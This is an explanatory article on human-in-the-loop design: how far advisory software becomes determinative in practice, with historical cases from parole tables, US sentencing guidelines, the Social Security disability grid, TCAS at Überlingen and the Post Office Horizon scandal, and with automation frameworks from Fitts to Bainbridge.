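# Human-in-the-loop design and the division of decision authority between people and automated systems

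## What makes a system advisory or determinative?

Human-in-the-loop design means building automated systems so that a person takes part in the decisions they produce. Benefits agencies, hospitals, courts, banks and armed forces use software that scores, ranks or recommends. A person often signs the result, but the signature alone does not establish who made the decision. A system is advisory if a person weighs its output with other factors and can depart from it in practice. It is determinative if its output fixes the outcome, whether or not a person formally signs it.

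Two offices might use identical software to help officers decide claims for housing support. The software gives each claim a risk score, which estimates how likely it is that the claimant doesn't qualify, and shows "deny" above a certain cut-off. In the interview office, the officer meets the claimant, reads the documents, looks at the score and writes a short decision with reasons, whether granting or denying the claim. In the one-click office, the file opens on a completed denial and the officer has four minutes. Confirming the denial takes one click, but granting the claim takes a written justification and a supervisor's countersignature, and any overpayment goes on the officer's record. Claimants with high scores get a hearing in the interview office but hardly any in the one-click office, even though officers in both have the same legal power to grant claims.

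A single benefit can also fall on both sides of the line between advisory and determinative systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation* describes the municipality of Trelleborg, where people met a caseworker when they first applied for financial aid and then had to reapply every month. If they reapplied online, rule-based software approved or rejected the application.

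### Formal and effective authority

Decision authority is the power to settle an outcome. It is formal when a rule grants it, and effective when the holder's judgement changes outcomes. The distinction comes from the economics of firms, where *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the effective kind "real authority".

In their model, a subordinate investigates a set of possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who can always overrule the recommendation. With probability *E*, the superior has studied the projects herself and picks the one she prefers. Otherwise she approves the recommendation, because a blind choice of her own could easily be worse. In those cases the subordinate has real authority without formal authority. If the subordinate has something to recommend with probability *e*, this happens in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. Software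 always has something to recommend, so *e* is 1, and an officer who fully examines one file in ten follows the score in the other nine.

Approving is the sensible choice for an uninformed superior, not a sign of laziness or timidity, so telling officers to be more independent won't help much if they still have only four minutes. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates.

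How much the superior loses depends on how well the subordinate's favourite project serves her, which is termed congruence in the model. The analogy to software is loose because software has no career to advance, but the people who chose the cut-off had their own aims. If they worried about overpayments, and the law gives equal weight to wrongful refusals, every result approved without examination reflects their priorities.

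A system can also gain effective authority before anyone is asked to approve anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's argument to AI and warns that managers may keep the sign-off while the system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them. An officer's freedom to choose between a full and a partial denial is of little use if the screen offers no other option. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a demanding standard for substantive approval. The person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or escalate it.

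### Gates and switches

The usual terms describe the person's role in a decision. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect without a person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, and a person can stop or change its actions. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes in individual cases, as with Trelleborg's online renewals. Some writers add a human "over" the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this person as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance.

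Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that "human in the loop" covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They replace the spatial metaphor with a causal test of whether a decision would still be made if the person were removed. If it would not, the person is a gate, and the role is constitutive. If it would, but the person could have prevented or altered it, the person is a switch, and the role is corrective. Approval and a timed veto are adjacent levels on the best-known scale of automation, but the person's role is constitutive in the first and corrective in the second.

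The test's result is clear for routine sign-off. If a denial cannot take effect until the officer clicks, it depends on the officer's action, however mechanical the clicking. If the denial goes out at midnight unless the officer objects, the officer can stop it but doesn't have to act for it to take effect. An officer who watches closely and lets it go out has made no causal difference to that denial, though they would have objected to a bad one.

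*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts arrangements by how much the person's answer can alter the computation. It classes a route planner that offers one route to accept or reject as "trivial monitoring", which is on the loop because the driver can only halt the process. If the planner offers several routes, the driver's choice becomes the last step of the computation. In an "involved interaction", driver and machine pass the problem back and forth, from where and when to travel down to the number of stops. Under Baum and Laux's test, the single-route planner is in the loop if the car waits for a yes. Their test is better for deciding whether a person must act, but the scheme of Chiodo and colleagues also shows how little a person can contribute when the only choices are "proceed" and "halt".

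Corrective control can come at three times:

- **During operation (synchronous).** The person can intervene before the individual decision takes effect. A supervisor who holds back a payment stop that afternoon has this kind of control. Elapsed time doesn't matter: if the agency releases decisions only after a weekly batch review, the review still counts as synchronous.
- **Afterwards (asynchronous).** The person reviews logs or audits past cases and changes how the system treats future ones. The claimant whose denial prompted the change has already had the denial.
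- **In advance (anticipatory).** The person sets limits on what the system may do, for example that no score may stop payments to a household with small children, and revises them in the light of experience. Without that revision it would be ordinary design.

Baum and Laux show how one vehicle can combine several of these roles. The driver is a gate for lane changes, because the vehicle waits for confirmation before making them. The driver is a switch when the vehicle reroutes around traffic by itself but can be overruled. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand has anticipatory control.

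An organisation can have different people intervene at different times. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) discusses a hiring system whose transcription module makes more errors for some applicants than for others. The person handling an application can disregard the automated evaluation and assess the applicant independently. A second layer can warn the others and stop the evaluation module, and a compliance layer can also propose repairs.

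Oversight requires more than having a person approve each decision. Baum and Laux use "overseer" only for someone whom the organisation has prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene and substantially reduce its risks. The officer who approves every claim with one click is in the loop but does not oversee the system in this sense. A well-prepared colleague who is only on the loop, but has a veto and time to use it, might protect claimants better.

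### Measuring influence

Knowing that a person must click leaves open how much the output weighs with that person. A simple measure takes the officer's denial rate when the recommendation is "deny" and subtracts the denial rate when the recommendation is "grant", on comparable cases:

influence = P(deny | "deny" recommended) − P(deny | "grant" recommended)

Suppose the rates in the one-click office are 95% and 10%. The gap is 85 percentage points, so the system is close to determinative. If the rates in the interview office are 60% and 45%, the gap is 15 points, so the system is advisory. There is no natural cut-off between the two kinds.

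If nobody does the opposite of what the software recommends, the gap in denial rates between "deny" and "grant" recommendations equals the share of claims on which the officer would follow either recommendation. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) describes each case by the decision the person would make under each possible recommendation. In some cases the person would make the same decision regardless, and in others the person would comply. With a "deny" recommendation, the officer denies all the "comply" claims as well as those they would deny anyway. With a "grant" recommendation, the officer denies only the latter.

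| Share of claims in which… | One-click office | Interview office |
|---|---|---|
| the officer denies either way | 10% | 45% |
| the officer grants either way | 5% | 40% |
| the officer follows the recommendation | 85% | 15% |

If some officers do defy the software on principle, the gap equals followers minus defiers and understates how many decisions the recommendation moves.

The cases must be comparable because denial rates can differ between flagged and unflagged claims even when the score has no influence. Suppose an officer never looks at the score. Weak claims tend to get high scores, so this officer might still deny 80% of the flagged claims and 20% of the rest, a gap of 60 points. The most reliable way to isolate the score's influence is to assign recommendations at random, which an agency can hardly do to live claimants but can do with test files. Comparing claims just above and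 just below the cut-off also works, but it doesn't measure the score's influence on claims far from the cut-off.

Even a clean gap between the two groups can miss part of a recommendation's influence, because the mere presence of a recommendation can shift decisions in both groups at once. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who saw no recommendation were cautious about answering yes. People using designs built around a recommendation needed less evidence to answer yes, although overall performance stayed the same. Detecting this shift requires a further group of cases with no recommendation.

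The override rate is easier to collect. It is the share of cases in which the reviewer, the person who receives the output and may accept, change or reject it, departs from it. A low rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping. Two officers might each override 5% of recommendations. The first, a veteran, would have reached the software's answer unaided in 95% of files and never gives way in the rest, so the software changes none of her decisions. The second, a newcomer, would have reached the software's answer unaided in only half of the files and gives way in 90% of the others, so the software changes his decision in 45% of all files.

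*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) formally defines responsiveness as the probability that a judge follows the tool when the judge's own decision would have been different. Responsiveness can never exceed the rate of agreement, because agreement also includes cases where the judge would have made the same decision without the tool. The veteran's responsiveness is 0% and the newcomer's is 90%.

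A high override rate doesn't prove that human oversight is sound either, because an officer may depart from the score out of prejudice or fatigue. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore calls for qualitative review of cases alongside the correction rate.

Researchers can get around this problem in two ways, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both. If participants record a decision before seeing the advice, researchers can take only the cases where the two differed and count how often participants switched. If they don't, a control group working without advice shows how much disagreement there was to begin with. Measured directly like this, the influence of advice can be small. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice.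 That figure may not apply to an office, because laboratory participants have no supervisor or caseload. Override rates from the field are separate evidence.

A reviewer's responsiveness can also change. Raji and Liu model three ways this could happen. Responsiveness could rise as the reviewer sees recommendations in a larger share of cases, and it could fall as "high risk" flags exceed the capacity to act on them or as the reviewer sees the tool make mistakes. If the first effect holds, a pilot that shows the score in half the files could understate the score's influence when it appears in every file.

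### What moves a system from one kind to the other

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions, controls all the differences between the two offices. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, ask what options, data, time and liability the person has. The housing example adds the default outcome and the paperwork for departing from it.

The default determines what happens when the officer does nothing. When the file opens with a denial already filled in, cases the officer neglects end in denial, whereas blank files pile up into a backlog that managers notice.

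Departing from the default takes effort, and it can also have personal consequences for the officer. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model these consequences as an extra loss to a reviewer who goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. In the housing case, suppose that refusing an eligible person and paying an ineligible one are equally bad, with a loss of 1 each. An officer who cares only about those losses denies a claim when the chance of ineligibility exceeds 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If the officer also faces a penalty of 2 for paying an ineligible claimant whom the software had flagged, the threshold for flagged claims drops to 1/(1 + 1 + 2), or 25%. An officer who has read the file and thinks a flagged claimant is 70% likely to qualify will now refuse, because the remaining 30% chance of ineligibility is above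 that threshold.

Such penalties tend to fall on only one kind of error. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. A wrongly refused claimant can at least appeal, and an agency that penalized officers as heavily for successful appeals as for overpayments would raise the threshold again.

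Requiring a written justification only for overrides also makes disagreeing with the system more work than agreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reasons for agreement too, auditing a sample of agreements, and ensuring that overriding the system doesn't harm a person's career. Writing reasons for every decision takes time, however, and busy staff may resort to stock phrases.

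The order in which an officer sees information matters as well as the amount. An officer who sees "deny" before opening the file may read the file for confirmation. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without seeking or weighing evidence against it. Recording a provisional judgement before seeing the output protects against this, but requires the officer to do the full assessment. Officers also need enough time. An officer with four minutes can't use the documents, the right to ask questions or the power to override, even when the rules grant all three.

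Austria's public employment service designed its jobseeker scoring system to stay advisory. The software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work, and the estimate affected which support they could get. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) records that on 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found no breach of European data protection law. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that advisers interviewed each jobseeker, were trained in what the score left out, and could see an explanation of it. They could depart from the score, and sometimes had to. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and offices watched for advisers who routinely accepted its output. The data protection authority had objected that people tend to adopt such recommendations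 anyway, and the court answered by pointing to the guidelines and controls. Those are evidence of how the service meant its advisers to work, but the influence measure is needed to tell whether they did work that way.

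## How did earlier institutions hand judgement to tools?

Parole boards, criminal courts, benefits agencies and airlines handed part of their judgement to tables, formulas and instruments long before anyone used machine-learned models. Their records run for decades, and in some cases the rules for using a tool changed while the tool stayed much the same, which makes the effect of the rules easier to see. Four facts about each tool show how far it was advisory: who could depart from it, what consequences they faced for doing so, what reasons they had to give, and who checked.

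### Parole prediction

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled from three prisons. He sorted them by 21 facts, including work record, type of offence and "social type", a label such as "hobo" or "farm boy". A man earned one point for each fact that put him in a group with a below-average rate of parole violation. Among the 1,000 men from Joliet prison, 1.5% of those with 16 or more points had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer. Critics objected almost at once that Burgess gave every fact the same weight, no matter how well it predicted violations.

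From 1933, Illinois employed specialists in its prisons to calculate parole predictions for the parole board, and Burgess (1936) promoted the method in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*. The predictions were purely advisory, since board members could ignore them without giving reasons and nobody checked whether they did. The categories used could still influence how board members saw a prisoner. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* traces early risk assessment, an ancestor of the scores courts use today, to a school of criminology that ranked prisoners from "normals" who had offended once to "incorrigibles" with supposed inborn defects.

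The federal parole board gave the same kind of score much more force. In October 1972 it began a pilot that came to combine explicit guidelines with written reasons and an appeal. A table set a range of months to serve for each combination of offence severity and "salient factor score", which estimated the risk of parole violation. Examiners filled in a worksheet at every initial hearing. They could depart from the range where circumstances warranted, and the board's rules expressly let a clinical assessment override the score. A 1976 statute then required good cause for any departure and a specific written explanation to the prisoner. Caplan's *What Factors Affect Parole* describes a wider trend in the 1970s, when parole boards lost some or all of their discretion while researchers worked on actuarial guidelines.

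Better prediction alone can't explain this change, because the evidence that formulas predict better was already old. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared formulas with trained people predicting the same outcomes, such as parole violation or success in training. In all but one, the formula did about as well or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to nearly half of the studies, and people were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir et al., 2006) also found a modest advantage for formulas across 56 years of research on mental-health practitioners.

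Meehl accepted that people are sometimes justified in overriding a formula. A formula may give a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should disregard it. It is hard to distinguish facts that justify an override from details that merely feel important. Most of the studies compared a person working alone with a formula working alone, so they don't show how well people do when they see the formula's answer and can overrule it.

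### Federal sentencing before and after Booker

Congress gave the federal sentencing guidelines even more force. From November 1987, judges had to work out an "offence level" from 1 to 43 and place the offender in one of six criminal-history categories. Together these set a sentencing range, such as 33 to 41 months for level 20 with little or no record. A judge could leave the range only for a circumstance that the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, had not adequately considered. The judge had to state the reason, and the prosecution could appeal against a sentence below the range.

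Much of the judge's work therefore shifted to determining the inputs, such as the weight of the drugs or the size of the fraud. That created a constitutional problem, because a judge's findings could raise a sentence beyond what the jury's verdict supported. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sourcebooks of Federal Sentencing Statistics*, the Supreme Court struck down a sentence under Washington state's guidelines in 2004 and applied the same reasoning to the federal guidelines in *United States v. Booker* on 12 January 2005. The Court remedied the problem by making the federal guidelines advisory. The sentencing ranges did not change that day, so *Booker* comes close to an experiment in which only the guidelines' legal force changed.

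| Period | Status of the guidelines | Sentences within range |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2002 | Binding | about 65% |
| October 2003 to June 2004 | Binding, with stricter appeals | about 72% |
| 12 January to early April 2005 | Advisory | 61.4% |
| 12 January 2005 to 9 December 2007 | Advisory | 61.3% |
| 10 December 2007 to September 2008 | Advisory, with more lenient appeals | 59.2% |
| Fiscal year 2014 | Advisory, with more lenient appeals | about 46% |

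The first figure after *Booker* comes from U.S. Sentencing Commission (2005) data on 8,969 cases. The next two come from a later Commission comparison of about 266,000 cases, and the others from its annual statistics.

The apparent size of the effect depends on the starting date. The share of sentences within the guideline range fell by about 11 percentage points when measured from early 2004, but by only about four when measured from 2002. A 2003 statute had required appeal courts to review departures afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge, and the share rose while the guidelines were still binding. Stricter review seems to have influenced judges nearly as much as the loss of binding force did, although the statute also restricted some grounds for departure. A slower but larger decline followed *Gall v. United States*, a December 2007 ruling that required appeal courts to defer to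 trial judges even on sentences far outside the range.

Prosecutors as well as judges could initiate a departure from the range. In the first months after *Booker*, 22.4% of sentences fell below the range with the government's sponsorship, mostly because the defendant had helped investigators. Without that sponsorship, judges went below the range in 14.4% of cases and above it in 1.8%. Saris (2011), testifying to Congress for the Commission, therefore reported that over 80% of offenders still received a sentence within the range or below it at the government's request. Counting every sentence outside the range as a judge's override would include many departures that prosecutors had requested.

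Whether sentences change when the guideline range changes is a better test of the guidelines' influence than the share of sentences within range. Like any rate of agreement, that share can't show how many sentences the guidelines changed. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the guidelines in force when a man committed fraud gave 30 to 37 months, and those in force at his sentencing gave 70 to 87. He received 70 months. The Supreme Court held that using the later range violated the constitutional ban on retroactive punishment, even though the judge had been free to depart from it. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2020), the Court relied on data showing that sentences move with the range, and noted that judges must still begin by calculating it correctly. The Court was recognising that the guidelines had authority in practice, although they were formally advisory.

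The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Booker Report 2012* found that the guidelines' influence varied between regional circuits. Another part of the study, *Spread of Non-Government Sponsored Below Range Sentences by Circuit and District*, compared judges within the same district, who are more likely to see similar cases. The legal scholar Crystal Yang later found that differences between judges' sentences had roughly doubled after *Booker*. Judges used their regained discretion differently, so the sentences of similar defendants depended more on which judge they were assigned.

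A critic argues in *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* that the guidelines manual was never updated to reflect its new status. Under the manual, courts should still consider most personal characteristics only in extraordinary cases, although the law requires judges to consider them in every case. A judge who follows the manual closely may therefore treat it as more binding than it is.

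### The disability grid

The Social Security Administration left its decision-makers less room to depart from its guidelines at the last step of a disability decision. To receive benefits, a claimant who can no longer do their old job must be unable to do other work that exists in the national economy. Officials used to decide this case by case. In 1978 the agency issued the medical-vocational guidelines, known as the grid, to make these decisions faster and more consistent.

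An administrative law judge (the official who hears the claimant's appeal within the agency) makes findings on physical capacity, age, education and work experience. If the findings match a row of the grid, the row gives the result, "disabled" or "not disabled". The judge cannot depart from that result just because it seems harsh. If the findings don't match, for instance because the claimant's main limitation is a mental illness, the grid serves only as a framework and the judge needs other evidence.

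The Social Security Administration's *SSR 83-46c* (1983) describes the case that tested the scheme. Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid, had a back condition and high blood pressure. The judge found that she couldn't return to her old job but could do "light work", and under the grid that made her "not disabled". A federal appeals court objected that nobody had named specific jobs she could do, so she had nothing concrete to contest.

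In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It accepted that the statute calls for individual hearings but held that an agency may still settle some classes of issue by general rule. One such issue is which jobs exist in the economy, since that doesn't vary from one claimant to the next. The Court also held that Campbell didn't need a fresh chance to dispute those facts, because the public rulemaking process had already tested them.

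The grid decided the outcome once the judge had made the findings, but the judge kept a great deal of authority over those findings. If the judge had found that Campbell could do only sedentary work, the grid would have classed her as disabled, given her age, limited education and unskilled background. The finding on capacity decided her claim, and the judge based it on medical evidence and a conversation at a hearing. Justice Marshall, dissenting in part, thought the hearing had not explored her abilities properly. Federal courts and higher reviewers within the agency could check such findings, but after *Campbell* a claimant had little to gain from challenging the grid itself.

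### Collision warnings in the cockpit

Airliners carry a device called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. If a collision looks close, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. The devices on two converging aircraft coordinate, so one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend".

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working two stations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian jet's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS and the Russian pilots kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller, who could not see the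 TCAS instructions, repeated his own. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

In their 2004 report, Germany's air accident investigators attributed the accident to more than a crew ignoring an alarm. The Russian airline's manual described air traffic control as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid. International rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Each crew had a defensible reason for actions that together proved fatal.

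In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must immediately follow an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must report the instruction as soon as they can, and the controller must then stop directing the aircraft until the crew says the conflict is over. Investigators can later check the crew's response against the flight recorder.

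The case for obeying the device is that pilots have only seconds to act, and the safety of each instruction depends on the other crew following theirs. A pilot who overrides an instruction on a reasonable reading of the situation can undo the other crew's correct response. This case holds even if the device's judgement is no better than a controller's. Few office decisions have this structure. One benefits officer overriding a score doesn't make the next officer's decision less sound.

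### Computer evidence and the Post Office

English criminal courts once required proof that a computer was working properly before they would admit its records. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 placed that burden on whoever relied on the records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in 1999. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, explains that under the common-law presumption that replaced it, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not.

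Horizon was the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, whose branches are mostly run by self-employed subpostmasters. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) concludes that bugs produced illusory gains and losses in branch accounts and that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters cover the shortfalls and prosecuted many of them itself. Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years (Mayer Brown, 2025). That jump alone should have prompted someone to examine the system. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

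Juries and magistrates had formal authority to reject Horizon's figures, but defendants needed evidence of a fault to persuade them, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs. Challenging the figures was also difficult well before trial. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon gave subpostmasters no way to dispute a shortfall on the system. Some signed off figures they doubted so that they could keep trading, and later faced charges of false accounting. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly left welfare recipients to disprove debts that a computer had calculated.

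The legal presumption's part in causing the convictions is less certain than the parliamentary debate suggests. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says there is no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. Some lawyers argue that proper disclosure of Horizon's known faults would have prevented the injustice without any change in the presumption. Both points have force, but the presumption can affect a case without being cited, because if prosecutors don't have to prepare proof of reliability, the defence has no such proof to attack. Disclosure and the presumption are also connected. A group of lawyers and computer scientists recognised this in proposals introduced by IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). They wanted the party relying on a computer to disclose its known errors and audit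 records first, and to prove its reliability if those raised doubts.

Reform has been slow. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sought views on the presumption until April 2025. Baroness Chakrabarti then proposed abolishing it through the Victims and Courts Bill. Her first version, in February 2026, would have made prosecutors show that relevant hardware and software were reliable. Her narrower version of 10 March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated plans to act through court rules instead.

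The practical objection to abolition is that nearly every prosecution now involves some computer record, so requiring proof that each system is reliable could severely slow the courts. In remarks that Parallel Parliament reproduces, Baroness Kidron countered by asking how evidence so pervasive could be allowed to remain above the law. Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister describing the requirements for such evidence in France, Germany and India. He concluded that all three are much stricter than England and that their criminal courts still function. The March amendment also answered much of the objection, because it did not affect unchallenged records. It did less to help defendants find grounds for a challenge, and Kidron asked in the same debate how anyone could contest a glitch without access to the system behind it.

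The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show how limited the alternative may be. Members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case, then approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June, changed nothing on computer evidence, so the presumption remained in place.

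### What made the tools binding

Accuracy does not explain which of these tools people had to follow. Burgess's table separated the Joliet men well by their risk of violating parole, but the Illinois board could ignore it. Horizon reported losses that had not occurred, and courts convicted people based on them. The TCAS instructions over Überlingen would have kept the aircraft apart, but they had no settled priority over the controller's. Sentencing ranges cannot be judged on accuracy, because there is no true answer to check them against.

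How institutions treated people who wanted to depart from a tool's output explains much more. Federal parole examiners had to write reasons, sentencing judges faced appeals, and subpostmasters had to find evidence that their accuser held. In each case, accepting the output was easier than rejecting it. Where the rules didn't allow departures from the result, as with the grid, officials still used discretion in the findings they fed into it. To know who decides, an agency therefore has to look at who supplies and checks the inputs as well as who signs the decision.

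These earlier tools differ from learned models in ways that limit the comparison. Anyone could work out a Burgess score or a sentencing range by hand, and a defendant could show exactly which finding had added months to the sentence. With a learned model, even the deployer may be unable to say which facts produced a score. The court in *Campbell* accepted a fixed table partly because public rulemaking had tested it, whereas a vendor can retrain a model without that process. Peugh could prove his disadvantage because both editions of the guidelines had been published. Pilots can safely give TCAS priority because its behaviour is standardised and they train for it.

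Horizon is the closest match, since people accused on its evidence could not inspect it. But its faults broke the rules of ordinary bookkeeping, and an expert with access could show that the sums were wrong. A learned model can give a person an unjustified score while working exactly as built, so proof that the computer was operating properly would not help that person.

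## How should decisions be divided between people and machines?

Parole boards and courts mostly made rules for tools they already had. Engineers and psychologists face the question earlier, when a system is still being designed and someone has to choose which jobs to give it. They call this choice function allocation, and most accounts of it start with a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts.

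### The Fitts list

The report contains 11 statements about what people and the machines of the day did better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint them:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding fast and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
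| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| inductive reasoning | doing many things at once |
| exercising judgement | |

Designers who take the list literally automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. In a benefits office, software would add up a claimant's income and compare it with the limit, and an officer would judge whether the claimant's explanation for missing payslips is believable.

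Several entries in Fitts' list are now out of date. Computers store and recall far more than people do, and machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts and his colleagues warned in 1951 that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. The rule can still be used if someone keeps the comparison up to date, and researchers still test it. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) studied it on a physical task that a person and a robot share.

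A deeper difficulty is that the person's share consists only of whatever engineers have not yet managed to specify. The psychologist James Reason described this as a paradox, in which a machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, while a task nobody can describe is left to the ill-defined flexibility of a human being. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that his attempt at a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

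De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that predicts how designers divide work. Its predictions are fairly accurate, because routine tasks tend to go to machines. But an agency can't conclude that designers are right to divide work this way just because they do. The list's nickname, MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), is also used in legal debate, where the "MABA-MABA trap" is the assumption that adding a person to a machine yields the strengths of both.

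### Levels and stages of automation

The list gives each task wholly to one side. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles, where operator and computer share the work. They proposed ten levels of automation, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
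|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
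| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The person must approve an action at level 5 but can only veto it at level 6. The scale is much less useful for showing how hard it is to disagree. The interview office and the one-click office are only one level apart, at levels 4 and 5, but the recommendation changed 15% of decisions in the first and 85% in the second.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so a system is described by a profile instead of a single number. The semi-automatic defibrillators found in railway stations, for example, have quite a different profile from Trelleborg's online benefit renewals.

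| Stage | Semi-automatic defibrillator | Trelleborg's online renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | High: electrodes read the heart's rhythm once a rescuer attaches them | Low: applicants enter their details |
| Analysing | High: software classifies the rhythm | High: software applies the eligibility rules |
| Choosing | Level 5 for giving a shock | Level 7 or above, depending on what caseworkers hear about it |
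| Acting | High: the device delivers the shock | High: no caseworker has to act |

The defibrillator operates at level 5 only when it advises a shock. The rescuer can decline that shock, but can't give one when the software finds no rhythm that a shock would treat. Benefits software could have the same asymmetry if officers were free to refuse a claim that it passed but not to grant one that it failed.

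Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to ask first how a given level of automation would affect the person's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of its errors are. Where errors have serious consequences, they favoured automating information gathering and analysis more heavily than the decision itself. This advice is sensible, but analysis can settle a decision in advance. For example, Austria's jobseeker score counts as analysis, but it leaves little for an adviser to decide if they have no other information.

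Levels of automation became part of official guidance. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes a table of them. Their scientific standing is weaker, and Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that their predictions differ from real-life observations.

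### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what is left for the person once the chosen level of automation determines which tasks the machine will perform. She drew mainly on chemical plants and similar industries, where automatic controls run the process and an operator takes over when something goes wrong.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. But designers also make errors that cause trouble in operation. They also can't automate tasks they don't know how to specify, so the operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over from it.

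Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring the system may no longer be proficient. Operators have to take over when the process is already going wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

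The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves in general and what it is doing at the moment. People keep general knowledge by using it. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time for this. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

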